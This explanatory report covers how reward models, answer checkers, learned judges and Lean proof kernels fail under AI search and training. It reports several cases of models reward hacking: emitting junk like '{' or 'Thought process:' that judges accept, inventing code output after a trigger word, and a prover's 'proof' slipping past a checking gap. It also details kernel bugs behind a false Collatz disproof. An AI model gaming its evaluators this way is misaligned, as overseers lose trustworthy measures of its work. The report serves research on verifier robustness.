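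Some of the defences bring back learned judgment. *SOL-ExecBench* combines runtime checks with a language model that reads the code, and *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) uses GPT-5 as a judge to look for exploits during training. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) instead runs each routine inside a working AI framework and measures the whole model's speed and accuracy from separate processes that the routine cannot reach. This brings the score closer to what users want and makes tampering harder.

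### Why a score may attract more exploits than a pass/fail check

Suppose that half of all candidates are legitimate solutions, whose scores can't exceed 100, and that one candidate in 10,000 exploits an error in the scoring program and scores higher. If a pass/fail check accepts both kinds, a search that stops at the first candidate to pass will return an exploit about once in 5,000 searches. A search that keeps the highest-scoring of 10,000 candidates will return an exploit 63% of the time, rising to 99% with 50,000 candidates.

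Evolution can make this worse by rewarding partial exploits. A function that dips slightly below zero between the test points scores slightly better than the true optimum, so it becomes a parent, and its descendants may dip further. A pass/fail check gives the deeper dip no advantage. But the same sensitivity to small changes also makes scores useful for legitimate search. For the cylinder problem, Georgiev and colleagues found that a score based on distances guided AlphaEvolve better than a count of touching cylinders.

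Bäuerle and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve's scores usually rise quickly at first and then level off. Near the true optimum, legitimate improvements can raise the score only slightly, whereas exploiting an error in the evaluator may raise it much more.

This argument that scores are riskier rests mainly on how the searches work, because Georgiev and colleagues did not compare exploit rates under the two kinds of check. Scores also have an advantage, since an impossible score shows that something is wrong. The researchers noticed the triangle exploit because its score beat a proved optimum. But on an open problem the optimum is unknown, so an exploit that gains only a few millionths looks just like a new record.

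## Exact-answer checks and learned judges in mathematics

Researchers have compared programs and learned judges most directly in mathematics, where either can grade a problem with a known answer. A rule-based checker compares the model's final answer with the answer key. A learned judge is a language model that assesses whether the two agree. Developers use learned judges because rules often reject correct answers that are written differently from the key. But in several training experiments, models learned to output a single punctuation mark, which the judge graded as correct.

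### How a rule-based checker works

A typical checker works in three steps:

1. It extracts the final answer from the response, usually by looking for a box or a phrase such as "final answer".
2. It normalizes the answer, removing spaces and formatting commands so that trivial differences don't matter.
3. It compares the result with the key, first as text, then as a number, and sometimes with algebra software that can tell whether two expressions are equal.

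If the key is 1/2 and the boxed answer is 0.5, the text comparison fails but the numerical one succeeds.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested these steps on 4,990 correct answers by rewriting each without changing its meaning. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two of the four were different settings of one library, Math-Verify, and they disagreed on half of the cases. In the library's default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the wrong rejections. Adding a full stop to an accepted answer could make the checker reject it. Real models don't produce all these variants equally often, so the percentages are not error rates for ordinary use.

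Xin also tested wrong answers that differed from the correct number by one. Three checkers rejected them all. The fourth accepted all 206 wrong answers when the correct answer was at least 10,000, and none of the 1,081 when it was smaller. Gupta and Joshi describe the same off-by-one bug, and Xin confirms that a relative tolerance of 0.01% causes it. If the correct answer were 5,000,000, that tolerance would accept any number within 500 of it. The bug would not appear on the AIME, an American contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

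Another way to find such bugs is fuzzing, which means feeding a program many awkward inputs to see which it mishandles. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) mostly fuzzed checkers with deliberately planted bugs. One of them took the first number in a response as the answer and accepted 83% of wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 23%, and a tighter numerical comparison cut it to zero. In 94 of 100 trials, a blind search that picked responses from a fixed pool and used only the checker's verdicts needed at most two tries to find a wrong response that the buggy checker accepted.

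Ray also ran some of the test cases through the real Math-Verify. It accepted all ten responses that mentioned the right number without marking it as the final answer. Whether this is a bug depends on the format the designer requires, but how a checker extracts the answer matters, because if it accepted the right number anywhere in a response, a list of every number from 0 to 999 would pass every AIME problem.

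### Strict rules and lenient judges

*From Accuracy to Robustness* measures how often three common checkers make mistakes on real answers. The researchers took an early-2025 reasoning model's responses to problems from four collections and used GPT-4o to label which final answers matched the key. GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample of 1,000.

Precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, was at least 0.99 for every checker on every collection. Recall, the share of correct answers that a checker accepted, averaged 0.86 to 0.93 depending on the checker and fell to 0.78 in the worst case. One checker rejected 45° because the key gave the angle as π/4. On general science questions, where answers take more varied forms, recall was 0.35 to 0.58, although precision stayed at 0.98 or above.

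A learned judge can recognize that 45° and π/4 are the same angle, so the researchers tried a hybrid in which a judge reviewed only the answers the rules had rejected. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each verifier and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. The average score was 55.0 with rules alone and 57.3 with the addition of a small judge that had no special training.

They then fine-tuned that judge on labelled examples, which improved its precision and recall on the answers the rules had rejected but made it a worse reward. This was the judge whose scores diverged from an independent grader's after about 450 iterations, when the model had learned to answer with a single "{" or a long string of gibberish. The best version of the model averaged 55.6, barely better than with rules alone. On a second set of training problems, training with the fine-tuned judge gave 55.5,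 compared with 58.7 for the rules. A judge can therefore become easier to exploit even as its accuracy on ordinary answers improves.

The researchers next gave a range of judges 13 kinds of junk answer to 471 problems. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted two of these kinds.

| Judge | Symbols such as "{" | An unsupported claim that the answer is correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 44.4% | 77.9% |
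| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.7% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| The fine-tuned 1.5B judge | 29.5% | 27.6% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Size helps, but not reliably, since the 72-billion-parameter mathematics version of Qwen2.5 accepted 37.8% of the unsupported claims. The most robust judges were the xVerify models, which give a verdict without writing any reasoning first. The researchers suggest that written reasoning gives a junk answer more opportunity to influence the verdict. When they trained a model against xVerify-3B, xVerify-3B's reward stayed within 0.004 of the independent grader's throughout. So not all learned judges are easy to fool, although a few hundred training steps without exploitation can't rule out exploits that the model didn't reach.

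Gupta and Joshi report similar failures from other studies. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, judges could accept a response containing only a colon. When a model trained against a vulnerable judge, 94% of its outputs became just the words "Thought process:". In another study, 5 of 10 training runs against a judge on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Fine-tuning the judge on strings known to fool it prevented these collapses, but a new search found strings that fooled the repaired judges 9% to 31% of the time.

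Some newer judges still accept junk strings as correct answers. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested two Qwen models released in 2026. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "{" as the answer to 84.7% of problems, but accepted almost none of the other junk strings. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems, "True" on 0.4%, and no other string tested.

Gupta and Joshi also cite a comparison of a rule-based checker and a learned judge on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Another learned evaluator they describe, a reward model, was stricter, accepting only 2% of wrong answers but rejecting 39% of correct ones.

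### What search does to a noisy score

Many learned evaluators give a score instead of a verdict, and a search can inflate that score. To calculate by how much, suppose the true quality of candidates is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evaluator's score is that quality plus an independent error with the same distribution.

The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the highest score averages about 4.6 (3.24 × 1.41). Quality and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of a high score. The winner's true quality therefore averages only about 2.3, while the quality of the best candidate in the batch averages about 3.2.

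The gap between score and quality widens as the search grows, but quality still improves. Errors like the ones above are more damaging because a junk answer can get a very high score. The last column shows the effect if one candidate in 1,000 is no better than average but the evaluator mistakenly gives it a score of 10.

| Candidates | Winner's average score, normal errors only | Winner's average quality, normal errors only | Winner's average quality, with rare junk |
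| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

When the pool contains junk, searching 100 candidates gives a better result than searching 1,000. At 10,000, the search almost always returns junk and does no better than picking a candidate at random.

An exact-answer check gives every accepted answer the same score, so a search cannot favor the one on which the check errs most. The check's errors come from what it leaves out, such as the reasoning behind the answer.

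This doesn't fully explain the training failures, because the judges in those experiments also gave yes-or-no verdicts. They were exploitable because one trick worked on many problems, as listing the trains did on SLR-Bench. A sound exact check requires the right answer to each problem.

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared search guided by a learned verifier with plain resampling. The guided search built solutions one step at a time, using the verifier to score partial solutions, and discarded those with the lowest scores. A problem counted as solved if any finished solution reached the right answer. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, guided search solved over 20 percentage points more problems than resampling when each method produced one solution per problem, but about 5 points fewer when each produced 32.

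The reversal was larger on harder problems. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, search with a different kind of learned verifier went from 7 points ahead of resampling to 24 points behind. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches analysed, the verifier had at some step dropped every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer. The models were small and are now old. Resampling also had an advantage in this comparison, because an exact check against the answer key picked out any correct answer among the 32 samples, while a user without the key would still have to find it.

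### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An exact-answer check tests only the final answer, so it also accepts solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read solutions that passed such a check. They counted a solution as a false positive if it skipped essential steps or contained a serious error, and ignored slips that didn't matter.

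One problem asks for a whole number in the continued fraction of the cube root of 2. The solution depends on the integer part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B calculated this sum as 3.32 instead of about 3.85, but the integer part is 3 either way, so its answer was correct. Another problem asks for the last digit of a tower of powers of 24. The model misread the definition and used a much shorter tower, but its answer was also correct because both numbers end in 6.

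A third response, by Llama-3.1-70B, described in seven steps with headings how one might derive and simplify a formula. It never derived the formula but still gave the correct answer, 245. A reader could not learn from it how to solve the problem.

More sampling did not remove these false positives. Wang and colleagues used learned scores to choose among as many as 256 solutions per problem. Automatically scored and human-confirmed accuracy both rose with more samples, but human-confirmed accuracy was lower at every sample size. False positives were more common on harder problems. They were also more common in general-purpose models than in models specialized in mathematics, and even the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math had a lower rate than Llama-3.1-70B. The experiments did not include models that reason at length before answering, so the rates may differ for current models.

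The measure most affected was pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of N attempts gives the right answer. Researchers often treat it as the upper limit of what a model could achieve with perfect selection among its attempts. When only sound solutions were counted, pass@N was much closer to the results already achieved by selecting with learned scores, so better selection had less room to improve results than it appeared to have under automatic checking.

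Pure guessing can also pass. If the answer is one of 1,000 whole numbers, a blind guess is wrong with probability 0.999, and the chance of at least one hit in n independent guesses is

1 − 0.999^n.

A blind guesser's chance of solving an AIME problem reaches one half at about 693 guesses, or at 500 if the guesser never repeats a number. With 256 guesses and repeats allowed, the chance is 22.6%. Wang and colleagues used 90 AIME problems, so a blind guesser would be expected to solve about 20 of them at pass@256.

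The size of the answer space matters as much as the accuracy of the comparison. On a question with four choices, three random guesses will pass more than half the time. If the answer is a long formula, random guessing will almost never work. Repeated guessing also helps only when the checker's verdict is available during the search. A search that stops once the checker accepts an answer benefits from making 256 guesses, but a user who can submit only one of them does not.

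Flawed reasoning matters when solutions become training data. Developers often have a model generate solutions, then train on those with correct final answers. Like the label-only check on logic puzzles, the verifier accepts a correct answer however the model reached it. Wang and colleagues argue that false positives in such data teach a model answers without the reasoning that leads to them.

### Random errors and errors a model can trigger

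A verifier's error rate says little about how much harm its errors will do in training. A common summary is the index

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. J is the probability that a correct answer earns a reward (1 minus the false-negative rate) minus the probability that a wrong answer does (the false-positive rate). On the MATH-500 figures above, J is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the learned judge.

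J is the rate at which a checker accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If the checker's errors are random, theory predicts that training improves a model whenever J is positive, though more slowly when J is small. When J is zero, the rewards carry no information, and when it is negative, wrong answers are rewarded more often than correct ones. The experiments that Gupta and Joshi review partly support this. In one, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on MATH-500 when the rewards on 40% of questions were flipped (J = 0.2), compared with 76% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped (J = 0.4).

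J can also underestimate the gains from training. Random rewards, for which J is zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some suggest that the model had already seen many of the test problems, while others suggest that the training algorithm strengthened habits the model already had.

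Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random verifier errors with errors that a model can learn to trigger. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these exactly, so the researchers could add a chosen error to the verifier and still measure true accuracy. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. A verifier that rejected correct answers written in a common mathematical format also mostly delayed learning, because the model stopped using that format and then learned normally.

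False positives that the model could trigger did much more damage. One verifier accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", even if the sum was wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the results, accuracy ended at 64.3%, compared to 85.6% with a correct verifier. When the trigger word was "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%.

The words had such different effects because of what the model wrote along with them. It learned to open with "Certainly" and then do a mostly correct calculation. Learning stalled once almost every response contained the word, since right and wrong answers then earned the same reward. With "python", the model learned to write code and then make up its output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. Each reward for such a response reinforced making up an output instead of doing the calculation.

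Egashira and colleagues also tested a verifier that accepted near misses, a looser version of the tolerance behind the off-by-one bug. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave. Accuracy stopped improving but did not collapse, because aiming for the right answer was still a good way to get close to it. A verifier whose accepted range was lopsided around the right answer made fewer errors than the symmetric one, but training with it could collapse, probably because the right answer was no longer the safest target.

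J doesn't capture any of this because it averages over the answers a model gives at one moment. Suppose a verifier is perfect except that it accepts anything containing "python", and before training, 1% of a model's wrong answers contain the word. The false-positive rate is 1%, so J is 0.99. Once the model has learned to write "python" every time, the verifier accepts everything and J is zero. A verifier whose only error is randomly rejecting half of all correct answers has a J of only 0.5, but it is far safer to train against.

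Measuring J repeatedly during training would reveal the change, but only with an independent way to tell which answers are correct. Training partly on such an independent check can also limit the damage. Gupta and Joshi report that using a correct verifier on every tenth step was enough to delay learning instead of letting it plateau. Preventing a collapse required using the correct verifier on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

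The same distinction appears outside mathematics. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, models explained why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request, and an exact program checked whether the reasons they cited were the real ones. Random misreadings of the cited reasons weakened learning. When the verifier didn't penalize irrelevant reasons, the model padded its explanations with them. The model's reward reached 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. A learned judge did no harm in this experiment, apparently because it still ranked better explanations above worse ones.

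#### Predicting which error a model will find

An evaluator's error harms training only if the model finds it, which is why Zhang's leaky tests inflated rewards without measurably hurting performance on new exercises. To predict which junk answers a model would find first, Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the untrained model produces each kind by how often the judge accepts it. With 256 responses per training step, a junk answer that makes up 4% of responses and passes 30% of the time earns about three rewards per step. One that makes up 0.3% and passes 90% of the time earns less than one, so the model should find the first sooner despite its lower pass rate.

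A small Qwen model trained against seven judges began to exploit the judge in 12 of 36 runs. In all 12, the junk answer it exploited first was the one predicted to earn the most rewards, but that answer had the highest acceptance rate in only 6. The prediction method also helps explain why the judge in *From Accuracy to Robustness* became exploitable after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original.

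Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the untrained model solved about 17% of the time. The training method rewards each response relative to others on the same problem, so an accepted "{" gets the largest advantage when genuine attempts fail and little advantage on easy problems, where most genuine attempts also earn the reward.

Small models almost never write such junk unprompted. Lyu and colleagues found only 19 examples in 174,760 responses, so they first fine-tuned the model to produce it. Runs without this step showed no exploitation. The results therefore show which weakness a model exploits first once it already produces the junk, not how often exploitation would arise naturally. The prediction also covers only the first exploit. In several runs, the model later switched to a string that the judge accepted more often.

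## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture and bugs in proof checkers

A proof checker, unlike an exact-answer check, examines every step, so lucky guesses and faulty reasoning should both fail. If the formal statement is the right one, a search can get an invalid proof accepted only by tampering with the checker or by finding a bug that makes it unsound. In July 2026, an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture passed both the kernel of Lean, the most popular proof assistant in AI research, and a second, independently written checker.

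### From source text to proof term

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that someone has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean does this by treating each proposition as a type, in the programmer's sense, and a proof as a piece of code with that type. Consider the statement that if p is true and q is true, then "p and q" is true. One proof of it is

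`fun hp hq => And.intro hp hq`

This function takes a proof of p (`hp`) and a proof of q (`hq`) and combines them with the rule `And.intro`, which requires a proof of p followed by a proof of q. The kernel works out the type of each part, finds that they match, and accepts the whole as a proof of "p and q". If `hq` came before `hp`, the types would not match and the kernel would reject it.

People and models rarely write such proof terms by hand. Lean builds them in three steps:

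1. The author writes source text, usually with tactics, which are commands such as "simplify" or "rewrite using this equation".
2. A program called the elaborator runs the tactics and produces a complete proof term.
3. The kernel checks the term and, if it passes, records the theorem.

The elaborator is large, and users can extend it with their own code, called metaprograms, which can do almost anything, including writing to the disk. In principle this is harmless, because any term the elaborator produces still has to pass the kernel. Lean can also list the axioms a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics needs three standard ones, and `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, appears in the list as an additional axiom.

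A single bug in the kernel can make every statement provable. `False` is a proposition that should have no proof, and by the rules of logic any statement follows from it. Someone who gets the kernel to accept a proof of `False` can therefore prove any theorem in a few more lines. In training, a model that used this exploit would get full reward on every theorem, much as a list of train names passed every SLR-Bench puzzle.

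### What Comparator and independent checkers add

The kernel also assumes that its input is well-formed. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, January 2026) violates this assumption by using a metaprogram to pass the kernel a negative number disguised as a natural number. The kernel's fast arithmetic then confirmed that this number was neither greater than a certain large number nor less than or equal to it. Hanson used that contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean reported that the proof depended on only one axiom, which is standard. The proof also passed lean4checker and SafeVerify, two tools that recheck Lean's compiled files.

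It did not pass Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs from untrusted sources. Henrik Böving, who worked on it, explained in the same discussion that everyday Lean cuts corners for speed because it assumes a well-meaning user. Comparator treats the submission as hostile:

1. The user supplies a trusted file containing the statement to prove.
2. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox that limits its access to the computer and blocks the network.
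3. It exports the resulting definitions and proof terms as plain text.
4. Outside the sandbox, it reads the text back in, confirms that the statement and axioms are the permitted ones, and runs the kernel on the proof.

In the exported text, Hanson's disguised number became an ordinary 4,294,967,296, and the proof no longer worked.

Comparator does not protect against errors in the kernel's own rules. Independent kernels are meant to catch such errors. Chris Bailey wrote one in Rust, called nanoda, and Mario Carneiro wrote another, lean4lean, in Lean itself. Breitner (2026), who works at the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, runs a website that tests such checkers on valid and invalid proofs. In February 2026 it covered five checkers, three of which were complete. But like any test suite, its set of proofs has gaps, and Lean's developers added the July exploit only afterwards.

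### The disproof and its two bugs

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Mathematicians have tested the conjecture extensively but have found no counterexample or proof.

Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture on July 25. It contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. Comparator did not catch the flaw, because it survived the export to text.

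On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour and released a patched version after Breitner reviewed and improved the fix. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), which describes that version, is also dated July 28.

The bug in the official kernel involved inductive types, which are defined by listing the ways to build their values. A list, for instance, is either empty or an item followed by another list. Such a definition is nested if the new type appears inside another type, as when a tree consists of a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles nested definitions by generating an auxiliary type. If a parameter was not used to build values, the auxiliary type omitted it, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. An invalid expression there could lead to a proof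 of `False`. Lean's elaborator would have caught the invalid expression, but a metaprogram can send a definition straight to the kernel.

nanoda did check that position. Its own bug was in projections, expressions that extract one field from a structure, where it failed to verify which type of structure the expression named. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and nanoda's fix came a week before the report of the Lean bug. Kumar's proof put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in a place that the official kernel never checked.

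Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such bugs had just become available.

Kumar was not trying to pass off the result as real. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a September 2026 post by two formal-methods specialists who give their names as Max and Thomas, describes him as using the bug "cheekily" to launch a company whose product relies on Candle. Candle is a proof checker that Kumar co-authored and whose own code has a correctness proof. The case therefore shows that a determined person with a model could get one false proof past two kernels, but it is not an example of a model finding the bug by accident while legitimately working on the conjecture.

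The false disproof changed how de Moura spoke about the Lean kernel. In slides from that spring, he had predicted that AI agents in training would find every shortcut, and called the kernel "the one thing they can't fake". *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that, after the disproof, de Moura commented, "This is going to keep happening."

### Bugs that people went looking for

Most of the other evidence also comes from deliberate searches. Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's kernel with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and a fix came out on July 22, three days before Kumar published. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting the bug required a malicious metaprogram in the same process as the kernel. Such a program could already get a bad proof accepted in cruder ways, and the bug did not affect Comparator.

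After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used a model specialized in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in the kernel, which led to six fixes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classes three of the six as soundness problems and a fourth as a possible one. Only one affected Comparator users. In August, Selsam reported three more routes to a proof of `False`, found with OpenAI's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) points out that all three needed specially constructed input, so they matter for proofs from an untrusted source but not for someone checking their own work.

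*Lean4Lean* (2024) states that nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. For Lean 4, the developers extended the kernel to make it faster, adding built-in arithmetic on large numbers, nested inductive types and a new kind of projection. These changes introduced some soundness bugs. The two bugs behind the Collatz disproof concerned nested inductive types and projections. In August, Lean's developers also began to require a newer version of the library used for large-number arithmetic, because older versions could give wrong results in rare cases.

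Some flaws lie outside the kernel. The security company Trail of Bits found one while using GPT-5.6 to test a new method of code review. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that Lean had two versions of a function for extracting part of a text. Given an extremely large starting position, the version used in proofs returned an empty text, while the compiled version returned the whole text. By using both, one could prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that prove any statement.

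That exploit is detectable because it depends on `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and trusts the result. Lean lists this trust as an extra axiom, so a check that permits only the three standard axioms rejects the proof. Lean listed no extra axiom for the Collatz disproof.

### A bug that a prover met while proving theorems

These discoveries show that the bugs exist and that models can find them when asked, but not how often a search for proofs would run into one. The best-known case of a search doing so is from 2025, when DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that DeepSeek trained to write Lean proofs, produced a "proof" with a gap that the checking process missed.

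The theorem was true. It says that if n non-negative numbers multiply to 1, their sum is at least n, which follows from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. The model tried to prove that inequality with `apply?`, a command that searches Lean's library for a useful result. The command did not complete the step, yet the check reported no error. Jason Rute, a researcher in the field, attributed the failure to too much trust in Lean's front end. If Lean drops a theorem, the kernel finds no errors, so the checking process also has to confirm that the theorem is there.

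The bug was in the front end, not the kernel. The model's use of it was an exploit regardless of intent, and there is no evidence of intent. In the discussion archived as GasStationManager (2025), *A more robust RL pipeline?*, Rute noted that nobody there had seen the model's reasoning and that the model may have treated the command as a legitimate step.

GasStationManager, a pseudonymous developer who maintains SafeVerify, argued that training makes such events likely. If a flawed checker supplies the reward, a model that explores enough will find the flaw and then exploit it more often. The developers would get no warning. One proposed way to detect this is to plant false statements among the training problems, so that any accepted "proof" of one exposes a bug. Rute doubted that this would catch everything, because a model may not seriously try to prove something blatantly false. Discarding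 the models that "prove" planted statements could also leave those that have learned to avoid them.

Another idea was to have a language model read the proofs without access to Lean. OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4 both picked out the `apply?` step in the faulty proof. But both also judged a different proof invalid, even though it had passed the checkers, because they couldn't follow its tactics. Newer models would probably do better, but using one brings a learned judge back into the process.

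Some of the 2026 bugs may also have turned up during training. Max, who co-wrote the September post, says it is unclear whether OpenAI found all of its bugs deliberately or came across some through reward hacking. The official accounts suggest a deliberate search, since de Moura describes a model specialized in cybersecurity and the release notes refer to adversarial testing.

### One proof that passes every checker

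Adding a second kernel can only reduce the number of false proofs accepted, because a proof then has to pass both. Two programmers who work independently should rarely make the same mistake. The table shows how this worked for the bugs found in Lean in July and August 2026, based mostly on the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) and de Moura's postmortem.

| Problem in official Lean | What happened with nanoda |
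| --- | --- |
| Unchecked parameter in nested types (the Collatz bug) | A week-old version accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug |
| Six mistakes that OpenAI found after the Collatz case | It caught all of them |
| Stored comparisons whose results depended on the order of earlier ones | It rejected both known exploits |
| A faulty test of whether a term is a proposition | It accepted the false proof |
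| A memory counter that could overflow | It was not affected |

The second kernel helped in most cases. De Moura points out that the false Collatz proof needed two distinct bugs, and he concludes that independent checking still works, provided users keep every checker up to date. The case in the fourth row, from three weeks later, is stronger evidence against relying on a second kernel. One false proof passed both kernels without combining separate bugs, which suggests that both contained the same mistake. Mistakes can also spread through copying. lean4lean had the Collatz bug too, because Carneiro had modelled its treatment of inductive types on the official kernel.

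Checking a proof with two kernels protects less against a search than against accidents, even if the kernels' bugs are unrelated. Suppose one unusual definition in a million gets past the first kernel and, independently, one in a million gets past the second. A definition chosen at random then has a one in a trillion chance of passing both. But a search that gets a separate verdict from each kernel can find the two weaknesses one at a time, in about two million tries. If the weaknesses can be combined in one proof, as they could in Kumar's, the false proof passes both kernels.

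How the checkers are used therefore matters as well as how many there are. If the only feedback to a search is whether a proof passed all of them, it gets no reward for fooling just one and has little feedback for developing an exploit. Keeping a kernel out of the training is better, because the training then hasn't selected for false proofs which that kernel accepts. Rute proposed something close to this in 2025, with a fast checker for training and a more rigorous one for any result that researchers announce. He expected good standards to leave only ingenious exploits, such as a true bug in the kernel.

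### Repairs, verified kernels and smaller ones

Lean's developers have so far repaired these bugs quickly. They posted the Collatz fix within an hour of the report. For Trail of Bits' bug, they merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days. Rechecking stored proofs with the repaired kernel also exposes any that relied on the bug. But repairs begin only after someone reports a bug. By then, a model may have spent weeks earning rewards from it, and fixing the kernel doesn't undo what the model has learned.

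De Moura calls restricting metaprograms a misguided way to secure Lean, although it would make the known exploits harder to write. An attacker can bypass the elaborator by writing compiled files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself.

A more fundamental remedy is to prove that the kernel is correct. In August, the proof for lean4lean did not yet cover inductive types, where the Collatz bug was. De Moura argues that completing that part would have revealed the bug. By October, Lean came with con-leche, a kernel with a complete consistency proof. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude models wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, where `False` has no proof. The kernel is also fast,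 checking all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds.

The guarantee assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle undermine the guarantee. The proof also covers only con-leche's algorithm, not faults in the compiler and supporting software that run it, such as the overflowing memory counter. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, with a proof that the new version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. An error in Lean's compiler is unlikely to also occur in Rust's, so a proof that passes both kernels has much stronger support. The command `lake check --paranoid` now runs the official kernel and four others.

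De Moura says that the current way of running external kernels does not scale to very large projects. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, has over 13 million lines, and another recent project has over 50 million.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argues that Lean's kernel contains too much. Paulson favours a design that Robin Milner devised about half a century ago, in which a theorem is a special type of data that only the basic rules of inference can create. The rest of the program can make theorems only by combining those rules, so it doesn't need to store a proof term and check it later. Complex features such as inductive types can then be derived from a few simple principles instead of being built into the kernel, where each one could introduce bugs.

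Paulson also doubts the value of independent checkers. He wrote that he knew of no case where one had caught a false proof that a kernel had accepted. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all six mistakes OpenAI had found. That weakens Paulson's claim, although OpenAI was testing the kernels and nobody had been relying on those proofs. De Moura also defends proof terms, because they let the kernel work separately from everything that produced them.

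The two sides disagree less about size. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle, which follows the older design, has had soundness bugs too, and Lean's developers are now working on simpler kernels. Breitner has built a tool, lean-inductive-models, that takes steps towards translating inductive types into simpler forms for a simpler kernel to check. It caught both exploits of the stored-comparison bug.

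### A wager on expert review

Even if a false proof passes every kernel, people may still notice. Max and Thomas bet $256 on whether they will. Max wins if, within a year of their post, all of the following happen:

- Someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it on Zulip, the Lean community's forum.
- It takes at least 48 hours to discover that the proof is flawed, either because it exploits a bug in Lean or because its statement is subtly wrong.

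The winner chooses a charity to receive the money.

Max, who works in formal methods and cybersecurity, expects heavy investment in training models on Lean and says reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat. A model that learned to defeat both the kernel and the systems monitoring it could probably deceive many people too. Max adds that security is never certain, since attackers have exploited the physics of memory chips.

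Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms for a living, also expects more bugs and more cheating. He argues that such proofs look odd when inspected. If the bad definition from the Collatz disproof is written as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Displaying it in the editor causes another error. Code that interferes with Lean's normal operation has to call distinctive functions, which a text search can often find. Reviewers can also examine the exported proof terms without running any of the attacker's code.

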